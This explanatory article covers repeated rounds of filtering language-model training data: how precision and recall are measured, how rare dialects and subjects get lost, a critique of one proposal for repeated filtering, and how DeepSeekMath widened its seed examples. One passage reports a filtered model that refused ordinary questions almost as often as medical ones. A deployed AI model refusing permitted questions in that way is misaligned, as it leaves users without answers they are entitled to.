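# Filtering training data in repeated rounds: human spot-checks, bias and the loss of rare material

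## What a self-cleaning loop is

A self-cleaning loop is a procedure for filtering a machine-learning model's training data in repeated rounds. In each round, a model scores the documents in a large collection, and the developers drop those with low scores. People then read a sample of the results, and the developers use what these readers find to update the scoring model or its examples. Language-model developers use procedures like this on pretraining data, the trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from which a model learns to predict text. Researchers have also tried them on collections of captioned images.

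In this way, a small amount of human judgement can steer the cleaning of a collection too large for anyone to read. But a scoring model can misclassify unusual text as bad. If every round repeats the mistake, material from dialects, small regions and specialist subjects may become scarce well before anyone notices.

### Why models do the reading

Common Crawl, a foundation that publishes regular archives of the public web, collected 2.16 billion pages in its October 2026 crawl. A person who spent one minute on each page and worked 2,000 hours a year would need 18,000 years to read them all. Developers usually combine many such crawls. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents a language model from the company Reflection, reports that the company started with 245 billion raw pages and had 97 billion documents left after removing exact duplicates. Reading those at the same speed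 would take about 800,000 years. The pool is the full collection from which developers choose their training data.

Few developers want to train on all the text available. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) notes that the quality of text varies and that training on less of it saves money and energy. The survey divides every selection method into two parts: a utility function, which gives each item a number, and a selection mechanism, which turns that number into a decision, often with a threshold. A method that only keeps or drops items is a filter, and the survey uses the term data mixing when an item may also enter the training set several times.

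A filter can be a hand-written rule or a trained classifier. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open language model, describes rules for removing documents that are very short, very long, poor in letters and digits, or full of repetition. Together with a blocklist for web addresses and some smaller rules, they cut 252.6 billion documents to 38.7 billion. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) examines a common method in which developers train a classifier to tell a small high-quality collection from ordinary pretraining data, score every document with it, and keep only the top scorers. Many pipelines run rules first and a model second. In *CuraWeb* (2026), the model rates writing, coherence, completeness and safety, and the pipeline removes any document that falls below the threshold on any one of the four. That step alone cut the corpus from 34.2 billion documents to 23.2 billion.

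Whether filtering for quality helps depends on how much computing power the developer can use. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, trained models on a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. Filtering helped when the models were small or the training was short. Models with 330 million parameters or more, trained for long enough, did better on the unfiltered sample than on any of the five filtered versions. For a pool of 240 trillion tokens, they estimate that unfiltered data could become the better choice at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly 300,000 times what their rule of thumb gives for Beam's pretraining. Filtering therefore remains worthwhile for now at Beam's scale. They measured text prediction and performance on standard benchmarks, and the result has little bearing on filters that remove dangerous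 or abusive text for reasons other than quality.

### One round on 1,000 documents

Suppose a developer has a pool of 1,000 web documents and wants to keep informative prose and drop spam. Someone who read all of them would find 700 wanted documents and 300 unwanted ones, but the developer does not know this. The work begins with a seed set: 100 documents from elsewhere that people have labelled, half of them wanted and half unwanted. From these a classifier learns to give any document a score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means a closer resemblance to the wanted examples. The developer sets the threshold at 0.5 and runs the classifier over the pool. It keeps 640 documents and drops 360. (Some filters score harmfulness instead, and then the high scorers go.)

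Compared with the verdicts of our imaginary reader, the outcome looks like this:

| | Wanted | Unwanted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 600 | 40 | 640 |
| Dropped | 100 | 260 | 360 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of kept documents that are wanted, here 600 of 640, or 94%. Recall is the share of wanted documents that the filter kept, here 600 of 700, or 86%. The 100 wanted documents in the dropped pile are false removals, meaning documents that the developer's criterion would have kept. The 40 unwanted documents in the kept pile are missed bad items. The retention rate is the share of all documents that the filter keeps, wanted or not, here 64%. A stricter threshold would usually raise precision and lower recall.

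Many researchers treat a filter as a detector of bad material and calculate precision and recall for the dropped documents, so published figures need to be read with care. By this method, the same filter has a precision of 72% (260 of the 360 dropped documents are spam) and a recall of 87% (it dropped 260 of the 300 spam documents).

High precision can also hide poor recall. Hemmatian, Hadjarab and colleagues (2026), in *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)*, filtered Reddit posts in several steps to give social scientists a collection of 527 million posts about distinctions such as race, age and disability. Trained coders judged less than 10% of the content in samples of the final corpus irrelevant, which means precision was above 90%. Recall can't be measured from these samples, because they contain none of the relevant posts that the filter removed.

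A real developer doesn't have the table above, so the round includes a human sample, or spot-check. If people read 50 documents from the kept pile and 50 from the dropped pile, on average they will find three pieces of spam in the first group and 14 good documents in the second. Fourteen in 50 is 28%, and 28% of the 360 dropped documents is about 100 false removals, which matches the true count. The developer finishes the round by adding the 17 misjudged documents to the seed set with their correct labels, retraining the classifier and perhaps moving the threshold.

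The corrections can also come from language models. Reflection used classifiers to sort Beam's web pages into mathematics, code and science, and refined the classifiers by retraining them on examples where they disagreed with judge models, which are language models prompted to grade documents. This costs less than having people read the pages, but the classifiers also learn any consistent errors the judge models make.

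### Four kinds of loop

The second round's effect on the 100 false removals depends on which documents that round scores. Four procedures with similar descriptions in the literature differ in this choice.

In nested filtering, the second round scores only the 640 documents kept in the first. Young (2026), in *If It's Nice, Do It Twice*, proposes this for filtering out harmful text, with a newly trained model as the filter in each round. Dropped documents are never scored again, so any removed by mistake stay out of the training data.

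Reflection used a nested loop to find its hand-written rules. For each subject area, the team took a random sample of thousands of documents, which a judge model had scored from 0 to 4. The team listed simple candidate rules and calculated how much each would raise the average score of the remaining text, relative to the share of tokens it removed. It then inspected what the leading candidates would remove and keep, applied one, and repeated the process on the remaining documents. It stopped when no remaining rule would improve quality enough to justify the tokens lost.

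When one filter runs on the output of another, their retention rates multiply. Rule-based filtering kept 31.7% of the tokens in Beam's deduplicated English web text, and a classifier then kept 45.0% of those, leaving about 14% of the deduplicated tokens. For scientific and technical text, the corresponding figure was 57%.

Re-scoring means running the updated filter over all 1,000 documents again. A document rejected in one round can return in the next if the updated filter scores it above the threshold, and a document that passed can drop out. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (Nicolicioiu, Ghotra and colleagues, 2026) re-scores captioned images in this way.

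In widening by recall, the developer instead starts from a small collection on one subject and searches the pool for more of the same. *OProver* (2026), which describes a system for proving theorems in a formal language, starts from verified proofs and trains a classifier to tell them from background documents. It then adds high-scoring documents from the pool to the seed set, retrains the classifier on the larger set, and searches again. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, collected mathematical web pages in a similar way, with people annotating web addresses between rounds. Documents are usually lost in this method because a search overlooks them, and a later search with a more varied seed set can still find them.

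The fourth procedure has no fixed pool. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses a loop in which a generative model produces several candidates, a user picks a favourite, and the next model trains on the picks. A kind of item gradually disappears as successive models produce less of it, but real data from outside the loop can bring it back. Ferbach and colleagues prove that without such data the loop converges on the outputs people rate highest and loses diversity. That proof does not directly apply to a filter on existing documents, because a filter with a fixed threshold keeps everything above the threshold and does not by itself favour the highest-scoring documents.

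### Skew in the pool, skew from the filter, and the tail

Now suppose 100 of the 1,000 documents are in a minority dialect, the other 900 are in the standard language, and 70% of each group is wanted. The totals are the same as before, but the seed set happened to contain no dialect, and the classifier gives dialect documents lower scores.

| | Standard language | Dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Documents in the pool | 900 | 100 |
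| Wanted documents in the pool | 630 | 70 |
| Wanted documents kept | 560 | 40 |
| Unwanted documents kept | 38 | 2 |
| Retention rate | 66% | 42% |
| Recall | 89% | 57% |

The dialect made up 10% of the pool and makes up 6.6% of what is left. When judging a loop, bias means a shift like this one in a group's share, caused by the filter. If a second round lowers the share again, the bias is growing from round to round, which is called amplification.

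The filter wrongly dropped 30 of the 70 good dialect documents, or 43%, compared with 11% of the good documents in the standard language. A low retention rate alone would not prove that the filter made mistakes, because even a perfect filter would have reduced the dialect pages' share if they had contained more spam.

The dialect's 10% starting share may itself be skewed, which is a separate issue from filtering. Its speakers might be 20% of the population but write less online, or the crawler might seldom reach the sites they use. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (2026), a study of repeated web crawls, cites several earlier audits of what Common Crawl leaves out because of how it is built. This kind of skew is present before any filter runs. A filter can make it worse, but even a perfect filter cannot restore pages that were never collected.

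Researchers can isolate a filter's effect by comparing the text that goes in with the text that comes out. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran four pretraining filters on Common Crawl sentences that mention people's gender or region of origin. The filters flagged mentions of transgender people, women and Central Americans disproportionately often. Human annotators judged a subset of 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged; the matching figure for the toy filter is 28%. The study tested sentences about these groups, and filters may treat text written by their members differently.

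Dialects, small regions and specialist topics belong to the tail of the pool, which consists of many kinds of item that are each rare but together may be a large part of the whole. Filtering puts the tail at risk because noise is also rare and odd. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) notes that filters find much of their noise among outliers, and so risk removing highly technical papers and minority languages with it. Reflection measured a loss of this kind by applying a widely used set of general-purpose rules to the mathematical, scientific and programming pages that its own process had selected for Beam. The rules would have removed 80–88% of the tokens in each subject, about 1.8 trillion in all.

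Tail coverage describes how many kinds of this rare material remain after filtering, and how much of it. It can fall even when the filter treats no group unfairly. If the toy pool contained 50 rare subjects with two documents each, and the filter dropped 36% of all documents regardless of subject, each rare subject would have about a 13% chance of losing both. Six or seven of the 50 would probably disappear in a single round, while a subject with 100 documents would almost certainly survive.

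## Deciding whether to filter more than once

The case for repeating a filter depends on how well one round works. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at the AI company Anthropic in which a small classifier removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. The researchers trained one model on the filtered data and another on an equal number of unfiltered documents. On multiple-choice questions about dangerous science, the unfiltered model scored 33.7% and the filtered model 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's accuracy above chance. Performance on general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly.

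Young proposes filtering several times, using the nested loop described earlier, and gives mathematical results but no experiment. Two of the results are weaker than they look, and a third is false as stated.

### The proposal

The developer starts with the whole pool and a constitution, which is a written description of acceptable content. In each round, the developer trains a new language model on the current corpus, uses it to score every document in that corpus against the constitution, and drops those whose harmfulness score reaches a threshold. Young suggests five to ten rounds with a medium-sized model. Ten rounds take ten pretraining runs, plus an eleventh if the developer wants a model trained on the final corpus.

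Young expects the first model, trained on raw web text, to catch slurs and direct instructions for violence. The second will have been trained on less of this material, and Young hopes it will therefore detect subtler cases. Young argues that most of what the early rounds remove, such as racist rhetoric, conspiracy theories, descriptions of gore and ideological manifestos, has almost nothing to do with useful knowledge, so little of value is lost. Hard choices would come only in later rounds, when the filtering reaches dual-use text, such as chemistry that serves both research and weapons.

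These examples don't fit the evidence for filtering well, because much of what Young wants to remove in the early rounds is toxic language, while the best results from one round concern dangerous knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which Young cites alongside the Anthropic experiment, found that models trained without text related to biological threats still lacked that knowledge after someone tampered with them. Filtering did not give the same lasting protection against toxic language or willingness to help with harmful requests. The paper suggests this is because dangerous scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small number of documents, while a model can be abusive without any particular knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also describes filtering as more effective on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

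### What the convergence theorem shows

Young's first theorem is that the loop converges, meaning the corpus stops changing after at most as many rounds as the pool has documents. This follows because each round can only remove documents and the pool is finite. The same proof applies to a filter whose criterion has nothing to do with quality.

Young calls the end point a self-consistent corpus, meaning that a model trained on it accepts every document in it. An empty corpus also meets this definition because it has no documents to reject, and the loop can end there even when a better end point exists. Suppose a pool has two documents, and a model trained on both rejects both. The loop ends with an empty corpus, even if a model trained on the first document alone would have accepted that document. Young leaves open whether a pool can have several self-consistent end points.

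The limit on the number of rounds also holds only if training on the same corpus always produces the same model. Training involves random choices, so two models trained on identical data can classify borderline documents differently. After a round that removes nothing, the next may still remove something, so a developer can't treat one such round as proof that the loop has finished.

A more useful theorem would concern the errors left in the data. *Iterative Data Curation with Theoretical Guarantees* (2025) offers one for a different kind of loop. That loop starts from a small prototype that people can check in full, such as a few articles from parliamentary proceedings, and then proposes additions and corrections. It uses tests of the data's accuracy, and the proof shows that errors vanish in the limit. Young's loop relies on the model's reading of the constitution, without an outside check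 of this kind. Young acknowledges that a vague or mistaken constitution will produce a corpus with the same flaws.

### Whether a second round catches anything new

Young also shows that if each round removes a share p of the harmful documents still present, a share (1 − p)ⁿ of the original harmful documents remains after n rounds. With p at 60%, the first round leaves 40%, the second 16% and the third about 6%. Young concludes that the filters do not need to improve from round to round.

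That conclusion depends on what "constant quality" means. If the developer runs the same model with the same threshold on the documents that survived the first round, it will miss all the remaining harmful ones, because it has already failed to flag them. The model's quality hasn't changed, but p has fallen from 60% to zero. For the decay to continue, each new model must catch harmful documents that all the earlier models missed.

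Successive filters might share a blind spot, a set of harmful documents that none of them recognises. Suppose this is true of 20 out of 100 harmful documents, and that each round catches 75% of whatever remains of the other 80. The first round then looks exactly like Young's example, but the later ones don't:

| Rounds completed | Harmful documents left by Young's formula | Harmful documents left with a shared blind spot |
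|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 16 | 25 |
| 3 | 6 | 21 |
| 5 | 1 | 20 |

Language models share mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested many models as judges on datasets of human preferences, and found that errors were about as correlated between judges from different companies as between judges from the same company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined models that grade other models' answers. A judge tended to pass a wrong answer if it would have given the same one, which inflated scores most for models from its own company or family. The two papers seem to differ on how much family matters, and neither studied filters. But the models in Young's loop would share a design, a training method and most of their data, so they would very likely share some mistakes too.

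Chen and colleagues came closer to testing a second filter on pretraining data. They tried adding a list of dangerous names and terms to their classifier, so that either could flag a document. This didn't consistently help, perhaps because the classifier already caught most of the same documents. They also tried a two-step filter that combined the classifier with a larger model working from written instructions. The larger model had done best on artificial test documents, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.96 against the classifier's 0.94. Yet the model trained on data from the two-step filter had slightly more dangerous knowledge than the one trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspect that real web pages differed too much from the artificial documents. Neither experiment retrained a filter on cleaner data, so neither tested Young's central idea, but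 they do show that a second filter can fail to help.

Even when the second round catches new material, it may remove too many wanted documents to be worthwhile. In the earlier example of 1,000 documents, 600 wanted documents and 40 pieces of spam were left after one round. If a second filter performs as well on these as the first did on the whole pool, it will remove about 35 pieces of spam and 86 wanted documents. Only 29% of what it removes will be spam, compared with 72% in the first round, because so little spam is left. A developer who cares much more about removing the last few harmful documents than about losing wanted text might accept this, for instance when filtering out weapons instructions, but it makes little sense for ordinary spam.

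### The cost in useful documents

Young also offers a bound on how much useful material the loop can lose. Let |H| be the number of harmful documents in the pool, |U| the number of useful ones, and |B| the number that are both. S is the share of harmful documents that the filter has removed, and K is the share of useful documents that it has kept. The theorem holds that

K ≥ 1 − S × |B| / |U|

If few documents are both harmful and useful, the bound promises a safe corpus at almost no cost.

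The bound is wrong. For example, a pool could contain 100 harmful documents and 1,000 useful ones, including 10 that are both. A filter that deletes everything removes all the harmful documents, so S is 1. It also keeps nothing useful, so K is 0, but the bound requires K to be at least 0.99.

The bound also fails for a much gentler filter that removes only the ten dual-use documents. This filter removes 10 of 100 harmful documents, so S is 0.1, and keeps 990 of 1,000 useful ones, so K is 0.99. The bound requires K to be at least 0.999. The proof assumes that only a tenth of the removed documents are dual-use, because a tenth of all harmful documents are. In the worst case, which the proof is presented as covering, everything removed is also useful.

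The filter that deletes everything points to a larger omission. The proof counts the useful documents that a filter loses because they are also harmful, and leaves out false removals. If F is the number of useful, harmless documents lost in this way, a correct version is

K ≥ 1 − (min(S × |H|, |B|) + F) / |U|

where "min" means the smaller of the two quantities. In the example of 1,000 documents, treat spam as harmful and assume that no document is both spam and wanted. Young's bound then gives K ≥ 1, which would mean that the filter lost nothing. It actually lost 100 of 700 wanted documents, and the corrected bound gives the true figure, 0.86.

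F can be large. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports an audit of a safety classifier that sorts documents into six levels, from safe to severe. Of 975 documents that the classifier had rated severe, the audit confirmed 2.7% as severe and found 61% benign, or more than 20 benign documents for each severe one. Typical mistakes included source code, safety data sheets and records of who owns a web address. The project did not lose these documents, because it attached written reflections to them instead of deleting them, and some of the benign documents were spam that few developers would miss. Chen and colleagues had better results with a narrower target. The samples they read of what their classifier had flagged matched the weapons information they wanted to remove. A developer therefore has to measure F for each filter and can't infer it from the overlap between harmful and useful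 text.

### Whether a clean model can still recognise harm

Each model in Young's loop is trained on less harmful text than the one before, and each has to recognise what is left. Young thinks this may help, because overtly harmful text would look strange to a model trained on encyclopedias, textbooks and scientific papers, which would make it easier to identify. But Young also concedes that a model may need training on harmful content to recognise it. In that case the filters would get worse each round, and the loop could stall or drift.

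Filtering out toxic text can make a model worse at identifying toxicity. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on differently filtered versions of C4, a large corpus of web text. The strictest toxicity filter kept 61% of the data. The resulting model produced far less toxic text, but its ability to identify toxicity fell by an average of 5.2% across four test sets. On the set where the unfiltered model scored lowest, the score dropped from 84.2 to 75.6. The model that identified toxicity best was trained after removing the least toxic 8% of the corpus. A shortage of data doesn't explain the decline, because a quality filter that removed more than half of the corpus improved identification by 1.8%.

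In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) kept the amount of clean text fixed and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, until these made up 25% of the data. Their one-billion-parameter models became steadily better at detecting toxic statements. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity also did better with the 4chan data, but only by about one percentage point on average. The effect is modest, and these models are tiny by current standards. A filtered corpus might still contain enough toxic text for a much larger model to learn to detect it well.

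Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed an entire subject, medicine, from the training data as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They fitted a simple classifier to each model's internal activity, using about two million labelled tokens, to see whether the model still represented the difference between medical and other text. The filtered models did almost as well as an unfiltered one on this test, and the gap shrank as the models grew, but they did much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease.

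Rathi and Radford's explanation is that medical vocabulary stands out to a model that has hardly seen any. Toxic text stands out less because it mostly uses words that the model has met in innocent contexts. Young's argument about strangeness is therefore plausible for a missing subject but doubtful for abusive language. Even with a missing subject, a filter may need to make finer distinctions. Removing dangerous virology while keeping ordinary medicine, for example, requires a model that can tell the two apart, and that kind of distinction became less accurate in the experiment.

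A model may also fail to act on a difference it represents internally. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model whose data they had filtered by removing whole documents, as Young proposes, refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Models did better when the researchers had removed only the individual medical tokens from each document.

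Training each new filter on the previous filter's labels doesn't reliably solve the problem. Rathi and Radford used a small, weak classifier to label some data, then trained a classifier built on a much larger model to reproduce those labels. The new classifier was better than the weak one at judging single tokens but consistently worse at judging whole documents.

### Small biases in successive models

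Young's loop works only if later models notice things that earlier ones missed. But their judgement could also get worse, as Quintin Pope, Owen Dudney and Roman Engeler describe in an earlier research agenda, from about 2023, on AI systems that improve other AI systems. Suppose the first model is slightly biased against a demographic group, and part of its job is to remove texts that it finds implausible. It will tend to remove favourable texts about the group and keep hostile ones. The next model learns from the result, becomes more biased, and filters the data again. The same could happen with political opinions, factual beliefs or a preference for one style of writing.

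This is a thought experiment, and Pope and his colleagues had no measurements to support it. They also imagined a looser process, in which the model may rewrite documents and add sources. Young's models can only delete, and they all work from the same constitution, which might keep them from drifting, but Young expects successive models to interpret that constitution differently as their training data change. Self-consistency offers no protection either, since a model trained on a slanted corpus may well rate the slant as acceptable. Even a bias that never grows can do damage if each new filter makes new mistakes about the same group.

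A second round of filtering can reduce the harmful content or change the bias in the data only if the second model classifies some documents differently from the first. Otherwise, it removes nothing. The newly dropped documents may be harmful ones that the first model missed, or good ones that the second wrongly rejects. A developer can find out which by reading them, but not from their scores.

### Auditing the corpus instead of the model

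For Young, another benefit of the loop is that people can inspect the corpus it produces. Nobody can yet tell what a model has learned by examining its internal workings, but people can read documents, and libraries, publishers and content moderators have long experience of checking them. Young therefore suggests running the loop and having people review a sample of the final corpus. If the sample is acceptable, ordinary statistics support a claim about the whole corpus.

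This is a sound way to check what is in the corpus, although a sample of kept documents can't show what the filter wrongly removed. It is less clear how much it shows about the model. The main difficulty, which Young raises, is that a chemistry textbook, a hardware catalogue and a logistics tutorial might each pass review but together help someone make a weapon. Repeated filtering could make this harder to notice, because it removes the obviously harmful documents and leaves those that look harmless individually.

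An experiment with images suggests that the difficulty is serious. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image generator on different versions of a corpus of 7.9 million pictures. Removing the 96,000 pictures that one safety classifier flagged lowered the share of unsafe outputs from 20.6% to 16.6%. Removing every picture that any of four classifiers flagged took out another 14.7% of the corpus, or about 1.2 million pictures, but lowered the share only to 13.6%. With corpora of equal size, the stricter filter lowered the share from 15.3% to 13.8%, so part of the drop from 16.6% to 13.6% may have come from the smaller corpus.

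An auditor would have found little wrong with the first filtered corpus, since only 1.0% of its pictures were labelled unsafe by a majority of the three other classifiers. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the generator can probably compose unsafe images from individually safe ones. Nine in ten of their prompts were meant to provoke unsafe output, and with ordinary prompts every model produced unsafe images only about 1% of the time. Text models may behave differently, but in this experiment a nearly clean corpus did not produce a safe model.

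Young also wants to keep every model's scores as a record of how the models' judgement develops. If a document scored 0.4 in the first round and 0.6 in the second, for example, researchers could see how the new training data changed the interpretation of the constitution. But a nested loop never re-scores the documents it has dropped, so researchers can see later models becoming stricter about a document but never see them reverse a rejection. Scoring the dropped documents as well, even without readmitting them, would fill this gap.

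### What a test would have to compare

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of Young's loop. Young notes that Meta reportedly used its Llama 2 model to filter training data for Llama 3, but no one has studied that step systematically. The closest experiment is the image-and-caption loop of Nicolicioiu and colleagues, where training only on self-selected data did worse than training on a mix of that data and the rest of the pool.

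A developer who wants a cleaner corpus has options that take less work than a second round, so comparing two rounds with one would not show whether the second is worth doing. One option is to make the first filter stricter. A fair test would compare repeated filtering with a single strict pass that removes the same amount of text, and would count both the harmful documents left and the good ones lost. Another option is to remove individual tokens instead of whole documents, which can improve filtering without a second round. Rathi and Radford estimated how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to match their largest filtered models on medical text. They put the figure at about a thirtieth of what the filtered model had used when whole documents were removed, and less than a seven-thousandth when individual tokens were removed.

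A developer can also test a second round on a small sample before running it in full. The first round already produces a model trained on the filtered corpus. That model can score a random sample of its training documents, and people can read the ones it would drop. If most of those should be kept under the constitution, another round will probably do more harm than good. If the model would drop almost nothing, the developer still doesn't know whether the corpus is clean or both filters miss the same harmful text. Examples of such text would help to settle this, but people have to find them.

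## Choosing the seed examples and widening them between rounds

Developers who collect text on a single subject can find pages their filter misses by looking at websites where it has already found many. People then decide which other pages on those sites belong in the seed set. Shao and colleagues gathered mathematical web pages for DeepSeekMath this way in 2024, and several other teams have adopted the method. It can bring in text quite unlike the original examples, but only from sites where the filter has already found relevant pages.

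### How the examples limit the filter

Filters with the same purpose can choose very different pages. *Nemotron-CC* (2024), which describes a general pretraining corpus from NVIDIA, compares two classifiers that select high-quality pages from the same Common Crawl snapshot. One scores educational value and the other informativeness. Of the top 1,000 websites in each selection, only 368 appeared on both lists. The classifiers may differ in design as well as in their examples, so the examples may not explain the whole difference.

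DeepSeekMath and most of its successors use fastText, a classifier fast enough to run on billions of pages. It learns a vector (in DeepSeekMath, a list of 256 numbers) for each word and each sequence of two or three words, then scores a page from the average of the page's vectors. With DeepSeekMath's settings, it ignores words that occur fewer than three times in the training examples. If the wanted examples include university proofs but no primary-school worksheets, the words on a worksheet give the classifier little evidence that the page is mathematical. If those words are more common in the unwanted examples, they may lower the page's score.

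fastText relies on spaces to separate words, which puts languages written without them, such as Chinese, at a further disadvantage. A whole clause in Chinese can count as one word that never occurs again. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeek-Coder-V2*, found that first splitting the text into short pieces with a language model's tokenizer significantly improved recall.

### DeepSeekMath's four rounds

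For the first seed set, Shao and colleagues drew 500,000 wanted examples from OpenWebMath, a public collection of mostly English web pages about mathematics, and 500,000 unwanted ones at random from Common Crawl. Some of the random pages must have been mathematical too, but probably fewer than 2,500, because *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a labelled web corpus from Essential AI, puts mathematics at less than 0.5% of Common Crawl.

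The team removed duplicate pages, ran the classifier over the 40 billion that remained, and ranked them by score. To decide how much to keep, they trained models on the top 40, 80, 120 and 160 billion tokens. They kept the top 40 billion tokens in the first round.

Many mathematical pages were still missing. Shao and colleagues blame this mainly on a lack of diversity in the wanted examples. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *MegaMath* that OpenWebMath's developers selected pages by the mathematical tags in the HTML, and so missed many relevant ones. A classifier trained on OpenWebMath is likely to have the same gap.

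To widen the seed set, Shao and colleagues grouped all of Common Crawl by website and calculated what share of each site's pages the filter had collected. They classed a site as mathematical if the share was over 10%, as it was for mathoverflow.net, a forum for research mathematicians. People then marked the addresses within these sites that lead to mathematics, such as mathoverflow.net/questions. The team added any pages under these addresses that the filter had missed to the seed set, then trained a new classifier and searched again.

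This saves human time because people judge addresses instead of pages, and one decision can add thousands of examples. The previous classifier missed the added pages, so the next one can learn more from them than from pages like those already collected. After four rounds the corpus had 35.5 million pages and 120 billion tokens, about nine times as many tokens as OpenWebMath. The team stopped there because the third round had already found nearly 98% of the fourth round's data, although an overlap that high can also mean that the search is stuck and still missing relevant pages.

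### Evidence from Chinese tests

Shao and colleagues compared their corpus with three others by training the same 1.3-billion-parameter model on each, for 150 billion tokens every time. MathPile consists mostly of research papers, and Proof-Pile-2 combines OpenWebMath with papers and mathematical code. The table gives the results on one English test and two Chinese ones:

| Mathematical corpus | Billion tokens | GSM8K (English) | CMATH (Chinese) | Gaokao-MathQA (Chinese) |
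|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.9% | 12.3% | 17.9% |
| MathPile | 8.9 | 2.7% | 1.2% | 2.8% |
| OpenWebMath | 13.6 | 11.5% | 16.8% | 14.2% |
| Proof-Pile-2 | 51.9 | 14.3% | 19.9% | 11.7% |
| DeepSeekMath | 120.2 | 23.8% | 41.5% | 23.6% |

Training on the English-centred corpora helped little in Chinese and sometimes lowered the model's scores. On CMATH, a set of school problems, training on the DeepSeekMath corpus gave more than double the score of the next-best corpus. The other Chinese results are less informative. The DeepSeekMath corpus gave 23.6% on Gaokao-MathQA, which is no better than guessing because the test is multiple-choice with four options. On a third test, where the model has to fill in the answer, the DeepSeekMath corpus gave 5.9% and Proof-Pile-2 gave 5.1%.

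Even the CMATH result doesn't show that the extra rounds were responsible. The DeepSeekMath corpus is much larger than OpenWebMath, and training a model on OpenWebMath for 150 billion tokens means repeating the same pages about 11 times. Shao and colleagues also chose to include languages other than English, which makes a difference regardless of the number of rounds. To isolate the effect of widening the seed set, they would have had to train one model on the first round's pages and another on an equal amount of text from the fourth.

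### Sites that nobody checks

The 10% rule saves people from looking at millions of irrelevant websites. But if the filter collects less than 10% of a site, nobody looks at that site, so people can't add the pages the filter missed there to the seed set.

Suppose the pool contains three websites with mathematical pages, and the first filter collects no other pages from them:

| | English forum | Vietnamese exercises | University website |
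|---|---|---|---|
| Pages | 10,000 | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| Mathematical pages | 9,000 | 900 | 2,000 |
| Collected in round one | 6,300 | 45 | 1,800 |
| Share of site collected | 63% | 4.5% | 3.6% |
| Shown to a person | Yes | No | No |
| Mathematical pages missed | 2,700 | 855 | 200 |

People look at the forum and add its 2,700 missed pages to the seed set, but they never see the Vietnamese site, where the filter has missed 95% of the mathematics.

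The share of a site's pages that the filter collects is the proportion that is mathematical multiplied by the filter's recall on that site. The Vietnamese site is 90% mathematical, so it would pass if recall rose above about 11%. The university website is only 4% mathematical and would fail even with a perfect filter. Failing matters less for the university site, since the filter finds most of its mathematical pages anyway, but the 200 it misses may be of a kind that the seed set lacks.

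A later round could still pick up the Vietnamese site. If the new classifier finds 12% of its mathematical pages, the share collected rises to 10.8%, and people can add the other 792 pages all at once. If it finds only 8%, the site stays below the threshold. The 2,700 new examples all come from an English forum, so they may do little to improve recall on Vietnamese pages. Keeping more than 40 billion tokens in the first round would also have put more sites over the threshold.

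Sites below 10% are common, even among those found by searching for mathematics. In *Data Scout*, Garg, Zahid and colleagues (2026) used a language model to divide mathematics into 405 subtopics and write 4,816 search queries about them. They grouped the results by subdomain (the full host name, such as cs.cmu.edu) and crawled up to 500 pages from each of 10,000 subdomains. Of the 4,824 subdomains that reached 500 pages, 76% had fewer than 10% of their pages pass a mathematics classifier. However, the classifier was strict. It passed 0.31% of pages in a random web sample, while a language model judged 1.35% to be about mathematics. Some of the sites below 10% may therefore have had plenty of mathematics that was badly written or too advanced.

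Garg and colleagues also show that the definition of a site matters. They started a crawler from 82 subdomains and let it move to other subdomains of the same organisation. The classifier passed 28.5% of pages on the original subdomains and 1.33% on the others. If the university in the example kept its mathematics on a separate subdomain, and the developer calculated shares by subdomain, the filter would have collected 90% of that subdomain. The developer would then have shown it to a person.

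A developer could also show people a random sample of sites from below the filter's cutoff, with extra sites in languages or subjects that the seed set lacks. Search queries are another source of examples, because a search engine can find pages without the filter. These queries also have gaps, as Garg and colleagues acknowledge, because a language model may write fewer or worse queries for subfields it knows little about.

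### The same recipe for code

Zhu and colleagues reused the method for code and mathematics. Their seed set included the programming forum StackOverflow, a software library's documentation and a mathematics forum. After three rounds they had 70 billion tokens of web text about code and 221 billion about mathematics. The mathematics text alone was almost twice the size of the DeepSeekMath corpus.

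For *OpenCoder*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) had no suitable public collection of web pages about code, so they automatically selected 500,000 pages from Common Crawl as the seed set. They kept the 10% rule and the human marking of addresses. For example, they added every page under stackoverflow.com/questions that the classifier had missed. After three rounds, they had about 220 gigabytes of text. They write that the seed set becomes larger and more diverse with each round, but they give no measure of diversity.

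Because Chinese pages were scarce, they published a handmade list of 29 address patterns for Chinese websites (18 for code and 11 for mathematics) and suggest sampling pages from these sites as seeds in future. Such a list can include sites that the 10% rule leaves out, because it doesn't depend on the filter having found anything there. But someone has to know the sites, which is harder for languages that nobody on the team reads.

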